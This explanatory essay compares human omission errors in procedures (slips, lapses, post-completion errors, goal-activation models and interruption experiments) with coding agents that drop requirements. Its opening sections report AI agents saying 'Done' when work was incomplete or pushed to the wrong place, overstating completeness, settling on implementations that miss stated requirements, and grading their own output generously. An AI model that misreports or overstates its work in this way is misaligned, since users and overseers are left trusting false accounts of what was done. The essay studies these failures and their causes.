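# Human Omission Errors in Procedures, and What They Teach About Language-Model Agents That Drop Requirements

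## What it means to leave out a step, for people and for agents

An omission error is leaving out a step that a procedure, or a person's own intention, called for. People mostly make these errors in tasks they know well. In his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason judged omissions to be the most frequent type of human error. Language-model agents are programs that let a language model carry out a task on a computer by itself. They sometimes report a task complete when part of it is undone, which looks much the same from outside.

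The standard human example of leaving out a step is copying a contract and walking away with the last page of the original still under the photocopier lid. Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, had 95 people rate 15 possible omissions in photocopying, and this one came out as the most common.

The agent case comes from a real programming session described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent had to get merged changes into an existing pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a shared code base. A pull request follows one particular branch, or line of work, and shows whatever that branch contains. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a server and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository,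 while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, so the pull request received nothing. The user noticed only because it still showed the old conflicts. The session belongs to SWE-chat, a public set of logs from January to April 2026. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude models produced 94.9 per cent of the SWE-chat responses labelled by model. That paper also examines 16,118 episodes, from SWE-chat and a larger collection, in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did. In 22.58 per cent of them, the agent had misreported its own work.

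### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) quotes Reason's working definition of error from his book *A Life in Error*. The definition covers every occasion on which a planned sequence of mental or physical activities misses its goal for reasons other than chance, so a pedestrian hit by falling space debris has made no error. Psychologists sort errors by what went wrong in the person.

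A slip is an action that departs from a sound plan. The psychologist Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defined it as performing an action other than the intended one, and drew on roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. James Reason became interested in slips after making one himself in the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into the teapot while making tea with a cat howling to be fed.

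In a lapse, the plan is also sound, but the person forgets part of it, as when someone goes out on an errand and leaves behind the letter they meant to post. In a mistake, the actions follow the plan, but the plan is wrong. Reason's example is a junior doctor who does not adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease because the doctor does not realize the disease requires it. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators could not bring the reactor up to the power their test required but went on with the test anyway, in serious breach of safe operating procedures.

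Norman used "slip" more broadly than Reason does. His table of slips includes forgetting an intention and skipping a step, which Reason classes separately as lapses. The distinction is useful because a reminder can prevent a lapse but does little to stop someone who is already reaching for the wrong tin.

"Omission" describes only the outcome, so an omission can result from any of these. The doctor who does not adjust the dose omits a step through a mistake, the person who forgets to post the letter does so through a lapse, and a mechanic who skips the final inspection to get home early does so through a violation. Norman complained that sorting errors into omissions and commissions (wrong or extra actions) does not help anyone understand the underlying mechanisms. He was right, but the category is still useful because an observer can see that a step is missing without knowing why. Reason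 found four points at which a step can go missing. A person may never put it in the plan, may forget the intention before acting on it, may leave the step out while acting, or may fail to notice its absence when checking progress. Because a step can be lost at so many points, he argued, we should expect omissions to be the most common type of error.

### Remembering to do something, and remembering when asked

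An intention held for later belongs to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right moment without being asked. Retrospective memory is recalling past information when asked for it. Prospective memory can fail while retrospective memory works. Someone who has just left an original in the photocopier would immediately say, if asked, that they should have taken it with them, but nobody asked when they finished copying.

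Between forming an intention and acting on it, people do other work, called the ongoing task. During that work they depend on a cue, meaning anything in the surroundings or the preceding step that brings the next action to mind. Norman gives the example of driving home from the university and meaning to stop at the fish store, which requires one deviation from his usual route. If the intention is too weak when he reaches that point, he follows the usual route and ends up "home, fishless".

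Forgetting of this sort comes in degrees. Sometimes a person forgets the whole plan and has only an uneasy sense that they should be doing something. Sometimes a person stands in front of an open refrigerator with no idea why. In the mildest form in Reason's chapter, a person carries out a plan, thinks it complete, and later discovers that an item is missing. This form is the closest to the agent's "Done". An interruption can have the same result, because someone who returns to a task may think they had got further than they had and so skip a step. Norman noted a stranger, related error, in which a person thinks about doing something, does not do it, and later remembers having done it.

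### How an agent works, and when it stops

A language model takes in text and produces text, in small units called tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI's Michael Bolin (2026), explains how Codex, the company's coding agent, uses a model to do work on a computer. Codex combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line for running programs, into a longer text called the prompt. The model responds with either a tool call or a plain message to the user. A tool call is text in a fixed format that requests an action, such as listing the files in a folder. Ordinary software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and feeds the whole text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a plain message.

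The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rule. At each step, the Codex harness resends the conversation history, which is the model's working record of the task. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may fill the window. When the text passes a set length, Codex therefore performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter version and continuing from that.

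Compaction can cause an omission that is at least a little like forgetting. If the shortened context leaves out one item of the request, the model has no text from which to recover it. But compaction never happens in a short task. The requirement stays in the prompt word for word, so an agent that leaves it undone must do so for some other reason.

The basic loop does not compare the finished work with the request. It ends when the model outputs a message instead of a tool call, and the model generates that message the same way as any other text. In Bolin's example, the final message is a report that the agent has added the file the user asked for, but the loop would end the same way if the file did not exist.

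Model versions differ in how they behave as their context windows fill. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, and that compaction alone did not fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the tendency. The engineer also found that agents graded their own output generously even when a person would have called it mediocre.

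### Dropped requirements

A dropped requirement is a stated part of a task that the agent has not done when it reports the task complete. An agent that stops halfway and lists what remains has not dropped any requirements. The term also excludes things the user wanted but never stated.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar category, overstated completeness, which accounts for 110 of the 339 false or unsupported claims they sorted, more than any other type. In one such session, the agent was asked to turn a text field for choosing a domain into a drop-down list. It changed one form and the code behind it, built the program without errors and announced "All changes are in place". But the same page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text fields.

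An omission alone does not establish its cause, whether a person or an agent left out the step. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, uses one label for an agent that planned a subtask but never attempted it, and another for an agent that stopped without recognising that work remained. Neither label fits a case in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026), in which the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, running in the mini-swe-agent harness, was extending a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. In its reasoning, the agent considered an implementation that would have met a stated requirement, but it chose one that did not, because of a preference that appears nowhere in the task. It failed two of the 69 evaluation tests. Among human errors, this is closer to a mistake, or perhaps a violation, than to a lapse, and a reminder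 alone seems unlikely to have helped.

The pull-request case is also hard to classify as an omission. The agent did push its work, but to the wrong place, so its error is closer to putting cat food in the teapot than to leaving the original in the photocopier.

### A task with eight requirements

An invented task makes these distinctions easier to keep hold of. A company asks a coding agent to add password resets to its website and states eight requirements:

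1. Add a page where a customer can ask for a reset link.
2. Send the link by email.
3. Make the link expire after 30 minutes.
4. Make each link work only once.
5. Allow no more than five requests an hour from one address.
6. Write automated tests for all of the above.
7. Describe the feature in the help pages.
8. When everything else works, remove the temporary setting that diverts all outgoing email to a test mailbox.

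The agent needs that setting while it works, because otherwise its trial runs would send mail to real customers, so it cannot meet the eighth and last requirement early. By the time that requirement comes due, the page works and the tests pass. If the agent stops there, customers who ask for a link will never receive one. Like removing the original from the photocopier, this step comes just after the main goal is met, and psychologists call leaving it out a post-completion error.

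Real agents do leave temporary files behind. *KISS Sorcar* (April 2026), which describes a coding assistant, makes deleting the agent's own temporary files a mandatory check before the agent may report success. It explains that without an explicit cleanup step, the files stay and clutter the project over time.

Now suppose that the agent meets each requirement 97 per cent of the time, and that success on one has no bearing on success on another. The chance of meeting all eight is 0.97 multiplied by itself eight times:

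0.97^8 ≈ 0.78

If an agent meets each requirement 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in more than a fifth of tasks with eight requirements (1 − 0.97^8 ≈ 0.22) and in nearly half of tasks with twenty (1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46). To meet all eight in 95 per cent of runs, it would need to meet each one about 99.4 per cent of the time. About nine in ten of the failed runs on the eight-requirement task miss exactly one requirement, so they are easy to mistake for complete ones.

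Failures may not be independent. If they cluster, the share of perfect runs rises, reaching 97 per cent when a run that fails one requirement fails them all. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, the share drops to 76 per cent. There is some reason to expect links between requirements. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested agents that received new requirements in stages. Of the requirements that had already passed and were checked again, 11.4 per cent failed a later check. In one project, an early repair led to a runtime error that persisted while the agent went on adding features.

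The equal rate of 97 per cent is also an assumption, and it may be the more important one for the eighth requirement. Suppose the agent meets each of the first seven requirements 99 per cent of the time and the last only 80 per cent. The average is still about 97 per cent, and all eight come out right in about 75 per cent of runs, close to the 78 per cent in the equal-rate case. But raising the last requirement's rate to 99 per cent lifts the total to 92 per cent, whereas the same change in the equal-rate case lifts it only to 80.

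Measured rates of full completion can be far lower than these figures. *Take It From Here* (November 2026) tested six combinations of model and harness on taking over ongoing software projects, with 37 targets to deliver. The best, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, delivered four targets completely (10.81 per cent), and the mean was 4.95 per cent. The agents had to work out from a project's history which requirements applied, which is much harder than reading eight items off a list, so these rates do not measure forgetting alone.

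### Explanation or resemblance

An agent that leaves the mail setting in place resembles a person who leaves the original in the copier, since both miss the last step and confidently report that the task is done. But research on human omissions explains the agent's failure only if the two share a cause, which can be tested. If agents drop final steps because reaching the main goal removes the cue for what follows, they should drop the mail setting more often as the eighth requirement than they drop an equally easy item in third place. A reminder just before the final message should also help more than the same words at the start. But the requirement may instead have been lost in compaction, the model may have settled on a different solution, or every item may carry the same small risk of being dropped. In any of those cases, the step's position after the main goal would not be the cause,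 and a remedy borrowed from pilots or nurses, if it worked at all, would work for some other reason.

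## Theories of why people forget steps they know

Whether agents drop final steps for the same reason as people depends on why people drop them, and psychologists have proposed several explanations. James Reason described the points at which a step can be lost and the features that make some steps easy to omit. Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair attributed omissions to a shortage of working memory, the small store that holds what a person has in mind at the moment. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton attributed them to the gradual fading of goals. Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein asked what brings a postponed intention back to mind.

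### Which steps disappear, and where

In Reason's account, a step can be lost in planning, storage, execution or monitoring. Someone who leaves an original contract in the photocopier could have failed at any of these stages. Even a glance at the stack on the way out may have reassured them, because the copies look complete with or without the original.

People sometimes cannot check whether they have done a step, because the evidence is gone. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason describes standing in the shower, unable to remember whether he has shampooed his hair, after the water has rinsed away any trace. He regards such inattention as a drawback that comes with skill. People carry out familiar actions smoothly because their minds are elsewhere, and close attention to a habitual action, such as running downstairs two steps at a time, disrupts it. If he is right, telling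 skilled people to concentrate harder is a poor way to prevent omissions.

The four stages do not show which step a person will forget, so Reason looked at features of the steps themselves. Several features make it easy to leave the last page of an original on a copier. The final copy drops into the tray, which falsely signals that the job is over. The original is hidden under the closed lid. Each earlier page had to come out to make room for the next, but no later action depends on removing the last one. By then the person is also thinking about what they wanted the copies for. Reason held that the effects of such features add up, which would let an analyst identify likely omissions in a procedure before anyone makes them.

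Reason's survey of 95 people tested this idea. According to Tim Albert's summary in the same issue of the journal, Reason had used the risk factors to predict the omission that ranked first. This is a modest success for the method, because the evidence consists of ratings, not observed errors, and covers a single task with a well-known trap.

Reason then turned to reminders. He asked 147 undergraduates how they remembered things they had to do, and they most often named sticky notes, diary entries and lists. Ten academic psychologists judged how well these strategies met five criteria for a good reminder:

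- **Conspicuity:** it catches the person's attention at the critical moment.
- **Contiguity:** it is close to the step in time and place.
- **Context:** it tells the person when and where to act.
- **Content:** it tells the person what to do.
- **Countability:** it lets the person count off the separate items.

A diary entry read at breakfast, such as "take the original out of the copier", does well on content and context, but by noon the diary is in a bag, so the entry is neither conspicuous nor close to the step. Reason found that the strategies the students used most also tended to meet the criteria best, which shows that people choose sensible reminders. The study did not test whether those reminders work, because nobody in it had to remember anything. Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2022) later tested reminders in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder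 Type*, varying how much people had to keep in mind. As the title indicates, how much a reminder helped depended on that load as well as on the kind of reminder. Reason's criteria cover the kind of reminder but not the load.

### Too much to hold in mind

Byrne and Bovair wanted to explain why people sometimes skip a final step that they know and usually carry out. Their 1997 account treats a task as a hierarchy of goals. When a driver fills a car with petrol, the main goal is a full tank, and the subgoals include taking off the cap, pumping the fuel and putting the cap back.

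Each goal has a level of activation, roughly how available it is to thought. The main goal passes activation to its subgoals, and a subgoal stays available only while its activation is above a threshold. Working memory has a limited amount of activation to share among goals and anything else being remembered. While the tank is filling, the main goal keeps "replace the cap" available. Once the tank is full, the main goal is satisfied and stops passing on activation. If the driver is also trying to remember a phone number, the subgoal may then get too little activation and drop below the threshold before the driver acts on it.

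Byrne and Bovair's theory predicts that omissions will be more common at steps that come after the main goal is met. They should also become more frequent as people hold more in mind, and people with less working memory should make more of them. Moving a step ahead of the main goal should make people less likely to forget it, as when a cash machine returns the card before it hands over the money. Byrne and Bovair's own experiment supported the two predictions about memory, with the highest error rate among people with less working memory who had a lot to hold in mind.

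Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, point out that the computer simulation behind Byrne and Bovair's account keeps the total amount of activation constant, so one item can lose activation only when another gains it. A completed goal therefore stays active and interferes with unfinished ones unless something else in memory absorbs its activation. Everything else being equal, errors should then rise as memory load falls, which is nearly the opposite of what Byrne and Bovair set out to explain. This objection concerns how the simulation handles activation, so the simpler idea that a busy mind loses the last step could still be right. But it suggests that crowding cannot be the only cause of forgetting, and that old goals must also fade by themselves.

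### Goals that fade

Altmann and Trafton built their model to replace an assumption that psychologists had taken from computing. Many earlier models stored goals in a stack, where each new goal goes on top and the goal underneath is still intact when the new one is completed. A person with such a stack would always know what to return to after a phone call. Altmann and Trafton argued that researchers studying problem-solving rather than memory had first used the stack for convenience, and that it had then become a theory without much evidence. In their model, a goal is an ordinary memory, and the most active goal at any moment directs what the person does.

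They give the activation of a goal as:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has thought of the goal, and T is the time since they formed it, measured in seconds in the worked example below. The formula simplifies one from ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind. In ACT-R, each time a person thinks of a goal contributes an amount that shrinks with the square root of the time since then, and the activation is the natural logarithm of the sum of these amounts. If the times are evenly spread over T, the sum is about 2n/√T. Altmann and Trafton drop the 2 because it raises every goal's activation equally and so doesn't affect which goal is strongest.

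Suppose that someone at the copier hears the phone ring and tells themselves four times to take the original. Sixteen seconds later, the activation of that goal is:

ln(4 / √16) = ln 1 = 0

After 100 seconds it is:

ln(4 / √100) = ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92

In the algebraic version of the model, zero is the threshold below which a person cannot retrieve a goal without help. The goal is at that threshold after 16 seconds and well below it after 100 seconds. To keep it at zero for 100 seconds, the person would have needed to think of it ten times instead of four.

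A person can also forget a step because a competing goal is more active. Suppose the caller asks for an invoice number, and the person repeats that request to themselves four times. If 16 seconds have passed since then and 100 since the copier, the invoice goal has an activation of 0 and the original goal has −0.92, so the person goes to look for the invoice. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. Activation also fluctuates randomly, so a goal only slightly above that level will sometimes lose.

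A heavily rehearsed goal stays strong after it is completed and competes with the next one, so people have a reason to limit rehearsal. Altmann and Trafton modelled how long people should rehearse each goal, balancing memory for that goal against interference with the next. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs and must plan several moves ahead. They estimated that players form a new goal about every seven seconds, and at that pace the best rehearsal time in the model is one to two seconds per goal. In an existing data set, players spent 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that needed planning, in both four-disc and five-disc puzzles, which leaves time to rehearse and to work out the next goal. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that this check is rough, and they took the seven-second estimate from the same data.

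Once a goal has faded and newer ones have displaced it, only a cue can bring it back to mind. Cues work by priming, which means that attending to one thing raises the activation of whatever a person has learned to associate with it. The association must already exist, so the person has to notice the cue both when they set the goal aside and when it is time to resume. A cue can be an object or a thought. In a well-practised procedure, it is usually the previous step. For example, opening a copier's lid prompts a person to place the page, which prompts them to press the button, so they don't have to remember the whole list.

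In this model goals fade by default, so people should usually forget the final step of taking the original out of the copier, but they do not. Altmann and Trafton infer that people have learned to treat the preceding step as a cue, and they propose that people resume a suspended goal if and only if a suitable cue is present. This general rule is hard to refute, because after any success a theorist can say that a cue must have been present. To test it, an experimenter has to identify the cue in advance and then remove it.

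Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, tested the idea that each step in a procedure cues the next. If it does, an interruption just before the final step should be the most damaging, because the person returns without the prompt from the step before. An earlier interruption should do less harm to the final step, since a person who resumes correctly will still carry out the step that leads into it. Li and colleagues expected an exception for steps that exist only because of how a device works, such as selecting a panel before typing in it. They suggested that people do not perform these steps as part of a chain, so an interruption just before one should make little difference to it. Their experiments found the predicted increase in final-step errors, and a similar effect for some, but not all, of the other errors.

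Altmann and Trafton's model also emphasizes the interruption lag, the few seconds between an alert and the interruption itself, such as when a phone is ringing but nobody has answered. A person can use this time to look for something that will still be there after the interruption and connect it with the unfinished goal, for example by noticing the copier's lit screen and thinking "original". They suggest that trainers could teach people in demanding jobs to do this deliberately.

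### What brings an intention back

In a familiar procedure, each step leads into the next, but an isolated errand, such as stopping at the fish store on the way home, has no previous step to prompt it. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, describe a puzzle that earlier researchers found when they tried to simulate such cases. A person who already has the intention in mind doesn't need to retrieve it, while a person who doesn't have it in mind has no cue that there is something to retrieve.

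McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess account, published in 2000, describes two ways people remember to do something they intended to do. Sometimes they monitor, keeping part of their attention on watching for the right moment. This is reliable but takes effort and slows down whatever else they are doing. At other times a cue brings the intention to mind automatically. Which happens depends mainly on the cue and the ongoing task. Automatic retrieval is more likely when the cue is distinctive, when it is strongly connected to the intended action, and when the ongoing task already makes the person attend to the feature that identifies the cue.

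Suppose a person is sorting words by meaning and has agreed to press a key whenever the word "tortoise" appears. They have to read each word anyway, so seeing "tortoise" can be enough to remind them. If they have instead agreed to press the key for any word that contains the letters "tor", sorting by meaning does not draw their attention to those letters, and they will probably have to keep checking for them. McDaniel and Einstein would therefore expect the sorting to slow down much more with "tor" than with "tortoise". The psychologist Rebekah Smith argued in 2003 that remembering an intention always takes some attention, in which case the sorting should slow down for both. If remembering sometimes takes no attention, a well-designed cue can remind someone of a step in a real procedure even when they are too busy to watch for it.

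A 1990 experiment by Einstein and McDaniel, which Trafton and Harrison describe, shows how much the cue can matter. Twenty-four people aged 17 to 24 and 24 aged 60 to 78 memorized short sets of words over 42 trials. They also had to press a key whenever a target word appeared, which happened three times. The target was a familiar word, "rake", for some people and an unfamiliar one, "sone", for others.

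| Proportion of target words that people responded to | Familiar target | Unfamiliar target |
|---|---|---|
| Younger group | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Older group | 0.36 | 0.94 |

Memory for the word lists does not explain this pattern. The younger people recalled more of the lists than the older people, even though their lists were longer, but they were no better at remembering to press the key. The sample was small. If the groups were evenly split, each figure in the table rests on 12 people with three chances each, and the 1990 paper did not report how much individuals varied. Even so, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar targets is very large. It fits the multiprocess account, since a strange word stands out, but it does not show that people retrieved the intention automatically. They might have watched for "sone" more carefully because it was odd.

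### Where the accounts disagree

Load and time are the easiest causes to separate. Byrne and Bovair would expect people to be more likely to miss the last step when they are holding more in mind, and their account gives the passage of time no direct role. In Altmann and Trafton's model, a longer delay weakens the goal by itself, and a heavier load does harm by adding new goals that compete with the old one. *Interruption of the tower of London task* provides some evidence for both effects. People solving a disc puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi took longer to resume an interrupted goal when the interruption had been longer, and also when it had been more complex. According to the abstract, limits on processing may matter as much as limits of time. But the study measured how quickly people resumed a goal, and people who resume slowly have still remembered it.

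The theories also disagree about whether steps at the end of a task are especially easy to forget. Byrne and Bovair think they are, because the main goal stops supporting the remaining steps once it is met. Reason's features can occur anywhere in a task, so a hidden step that nothing else depends on should be easy to miss in the middle too. An experimenter could test this with a procedure that has two equally isolated steps, one before the main goal is met and one after. If people missed both equally often, completing the main goal would add nothing to what isolation already explains.

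Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann (2015), in *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection*, favor the isolation explanation. Their simulation, again in ACT-R, combines the limited capacity in Byrne and Bovair's account with the fading goals in Altmann and Trafton's. The step a person has just done sends activation to the next one, but some of it spills over to later steps. Random fluctuation can then make a later step more active than the correct one, so the person skips a step. This is more likely after an interruption, because the person only gradually recovers their place in the procedure and so has less activation to send. Fading explains why people also repeat steps. They can recall the step before last instead of the last one, and so do the last one again.

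Tamborello and colleagues compared the simulation with data from 300 students. The students repeatedly worked through a fixed sequence of seven small decisions, with nothing on the screen to show their place, and stopped for typing tasks that lasted 13 to 32 seconds on average. The simulation accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the students' average results. Since it had earlier reproduced final-step errors from two other tasks, they concluded that final-step errors are ordinary omissions at steps that happen to be isolated. The fit to the averages shows that one mechanism could produce all these errors, but not that people's minds use it, and a different model might fit equally well.

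Trafton and Harrison extended the memory-for-goals model to postponed intentions. They assume that people constantly recall memories connected with whatever they are looking at, without trying to remember anything. Reading the word "rake" can therefore bring back the instruction about "rake" even if the person was not trying to remember it. The model also offers an explanation of why the familiar word was a worse cue. In ACT-R, the more connections a word has, the less activation it sends along each one, and the reduction is the natural logarithm of the number of connections. Trafton and Harrison gave each common word 15 connections to other memories and each uncommon word none. If the instruction adds one more, "rake" has 16 connections and "sone" has one, so the link from "rake" to the instruction is weaker by ln 16, or about 2.8. In the copier example, 84 seconds of fading lowered the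 goal's activation by only 0.92.

The modelers chose the number of connections themselves and fitted the model to the same 1990 experiment, so its match to those results is not independent evidence. The model represents automatic retrieval as the drift from a word to a connected memory, but it has no clear place for the deliberate watching that McDaniel and Einstein also describe.

Most of this evidence comes from students and volunteers doing artificial tasks for an hour or so. In a review of prospective memory at work and in everyday life, Dismukes (2012) observed that journals were publishing dozens of studies a year using variations on Einstein and McDaniel's method. Few dealt with workplaces such as cockpits and hospitals, or with everyday tasks such as taking medication.

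## Laboratory experiments on final steps and interruptions

Artificial tasks are useful for studying forgotten steps because people make errors in them often enough to count. Most people who use a photocopier remember the original nearly every time, so an experimenter would learn very little from watching them for a day. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reports that Botvinick and Bylsma, who studied interruptions to routine work, needed participants to make 50 real cups of coffee to produce enough errors to analyse. Other psychologists have built computer tasks that make people more likely to forget a step.

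### The load on memory

Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, used a game in which players fire a weapon called the Phaser at enemy ships. Players switch on a component called the Tracker before firing and must switch it off after destroying the ship. They have already won by then, so leaving the Tracker on is like leaving the original in the copier.

With nothing else to remember, players left the Tracker on 13 times in 140 opportunities, or 9.3 per cent. Byrne and Bovair then measured each player's working memory and, in one condition, added a second task of recalling letters. Li and colleagues report in a later paper that players with a large working memory and no letters to recall left the Tracker on about 15 per cent of the time, while players with a small working memory who also had to recall letters left it on about 75 per cent of the time.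 Error rates did not differ significantly between players with a small working memory and no letters to recall and players with a large working memory who had to recall letters.

The gap between 15 and 75 per cent combines two differences. The experimenters controlled when players had to recall letters but not the players' memory capacity, and people who score low on a memory test may also have learned the procedure less thoroughly. Missing a step 75 per cent of the time is also strange for a procedure people are supposed to know well, and the design of the game may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues point out that players repeated all the other steps in a loop until the ship was gone but switched off the Tracker only once, so they had less practice at it.

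### An interruption just before the last step

Li and colleagues studied where in a procedure an interruption does the most harm. Their participants ran a simulated doughnut machine on a computer. For each order they set up five compartments in a fixed sequence (dough port, puncher, froster, sprinkler and fryer). They had to click a selector button to activate each compartment before entering anything into it. Each entry disappeared once they confirmed it, so the screen didn't show how far they had got. They then pressed a button to process the order, read a report on the doughnuts they had made and dismissed it. The final step was to press the same button again, which cleaned the machine. By that time, a signal on the screen was prompting them to fetch the next order from a second computer, at a right angle to the first.

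Li and colleagues tested 35 students and analysed the results of 31. The four they excluded included two who had skipped the cleaning step on every order and so had perhaps never learned it. Each student filled 11 orders. On four of them, the screen switched to 75 seconds of mental arithmetic about packing doughnuts just before the cleaning step. On another four the arithmetic came earlier, and the remaining three had none.

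Li and colleagues also counted two kinds of error at other steps. In a sequence error, the person activates the wrong compartment, such as the fryer when the froster is next. In an initialization error, the person goes to the right compartment but starts entering settings without activating it. The table shows the average percentage error rates for this experiment and for a second one with a rarer cleaning step.

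| Error | Interruption just before the step | Earlier interruption | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: cleaning omitted | 29.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| First experiment: sequence error | 22.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| First experiment: initialization error | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Second experiment: cleaning omitted | 41.2 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| Second experiment: sequence error | 48.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second experiment: initialization error | 1.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |

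In the first experiment, interrupting people just before the cleaning step more than tripled omissions, while interrupting them earlier made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues had predicted this because only people interrupted earlier still have to dismiss the report after resuming, and dismissing it can remind them to clean.

Interruptions raised the rate of sequence errors by 22 percentage points and the rate of missed cleaning by 21, so they do not seem to have had a special effect on the last step. Without interruptions, however, people missed the cleaning 8.6 per cent of the time and made sequence errors only 0.6 per cent of the time. This difference could come from the step's isolation from the rest of the procedure, as Tamborello and colleagues would expect, from the report, which looks like the end of the job, or from the signal to fetch the next order. The experiment cannot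 separate these explanations because all three features were present on every order.

Initialization errors did not rise after an interruption, which suggests that the 75 seconds of arithmetic did not simply make people tired or careless. If it had, they should have made more errors of every kind, but they used the selector about as well as before and lost only their place in the sequence. The evidence is thin, with only three initialization errors in 99 opportunities right after an interruption, so the experiment could have missed a modest increase. But the second experiment showed no sign of an increase either.

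This difference also limits how much protection from interruptions can help. The students made 172 initialization errors in the first experiment, three times as many as the 56 missed cleanings. About two-thirds were at the first compartment, which the table leaves out because no interruption came before it. Forgetting to activate a compartment is also an omission, and preventing interruptions would not have stopped those errors. Li and colleagues mention work by Hiltz, Blandford and Back, who tried three ways to reduce errors at the first compartment. Explaining the purpose of the step did not help. The only change that helped was having people enter arbitrary settings specified by the experimenters, which left them with less to think about in advance.

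*Different Cognitive Mechanisms Account for Different Types of Procedural Steps* (Ament, Blandford and Cox, 2009) uses the term "device-specific" for errors on steps that do not contribute directly to the main goal, and counts post-completion errors among them. Cleaning the doughnut machine and activating a compartment then belong in the same category, yet an interruption greatly affected the cleaning and not the activation. This makes it harder to believe that interruptions harm steps that serve the user's goal and spare steps that serve only the machine. Li and colleagues suggest instead that people learn the cleaning as a link in a chain, but activate a compartment by recalling a fact about the machine.

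### An instruction to carry out later

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues analysed data from 34 new participants, who filled 18 orders each. Only six of each participant's orders required cleaning, and those began with a message saying that there was gunk in the machine and asking the person to clean it after the order. The person had to click to acknowledge the message and then work through about 18 more steps before it was time to clean. The experiment tested prospective memory, because nothing at the end of the order reminded participants of the message.

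Without an interruption, people forgot the cleaning 23.5 per cent of the time. People can evidently forget an instruction they have just read and acknowledged within the time it takes to fill one order. An interruption just before the cleaning raised the rate to 41.2 per cent. People also cleaned the machine unnecessarily on 45 of 408 occasions (11 per cent), which suggests that, besides forgetting to act, they sometimes lost track of which kind of order they were on.

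Without interruptions, people forgot the cleaning nearly three times as often in the second experiment as in the first, but the two experiments tested different people. In the second, the cleaning was also less practised and depended on a message, so either change could have caused the increase. The rates are also imprecise, because each person had only two chances to forget in each condition. People forgot slightly less often after an early interruption than with none, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

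### Shorter interruptions

A goal has plenty of time to fade during a 75-second interruption. Ratwani and Trafton (2011), in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, used interruptions of only 15 seconds, which participants spent doing addition. Thirty students at an American university filled orders for ships in a task adapted from the doughnut machine. They missed the final step on 9.4 per cent of the orders with interruptions and 0.6 per cent of those without (one omission in 180). Another 36 students did a stock-trading task with a better screen design, and their rates were 10.6 and 1.4 per cent, respectively.

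Ratwani and Trafton put an interruption immediately before the final step on only two of each student's six interrupted orders. If every omission on the interrupted ship orders occurred on those two, their omission rate would be 17 in 60, or 28 per cent, close to the 29.8 per cent in the doughnut experiment. This is an upper limit rather than a measured rate, but it shows that the two laboratories' results are compatible.

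The laboratories' results differ much more when nobody interrupts the participants. Ratwani and Trafton's students almost never missed the final step, while Li and colleagues' missed it on 8.6 per cent of orders. Ratwani and Trafton gave the final step its own button and let people start the experiment only after they had filled two orders in a row without missing it. Poor learning or awkward design therefore probably caused some of the omissions in Li and colleagues' doughnut experiment. Even with both changes, interruptions still made people miss the final step more often.

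Altmann and colleagues tried much shorter interruptions. Their task cycles through seven decisions, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, the person judges whether a character is underlined or in italics. At N, they judge whether a letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at R, whether a character is red or yellow. The word gives the order of the steps, so any literate adult knows it from the start. Three hundred students did this for about half an hour each, with a sheet of the rules beside the computer. Every six steps on average, the screen changed and they had to type a short string of characters before going on.

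Two hundred of the students typed a four-character string, which took 4.4 seconds on average. They performed the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time immediately after an interruption and 1.8 per cent of the time on later steps. The other 100 typed only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, and their rates were 4.3 and 2.0 per cent. The longer interruption roughly tripled sequence errors and the shorter one roughly doubled them. Both effects were gone by the second step. Errors within the correct step, such as calling a red character yellow, did not increase, so people lost their place but could still do the work, as with the doughnut machine.

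The shorter interruption lasted no longer than a single step of the task. If the harm came only from memory fading over time, this interruption should have had little effect, because in ordinary work the same delay separates each step from the one two steps later. Altmann and colleagues conclude that interruptions do harm by shifting the person's focus, which cuts off the activation spreading from the last step to the next. Even a two-second question from a colleague may therefore do some of the harm of a longer conversation.

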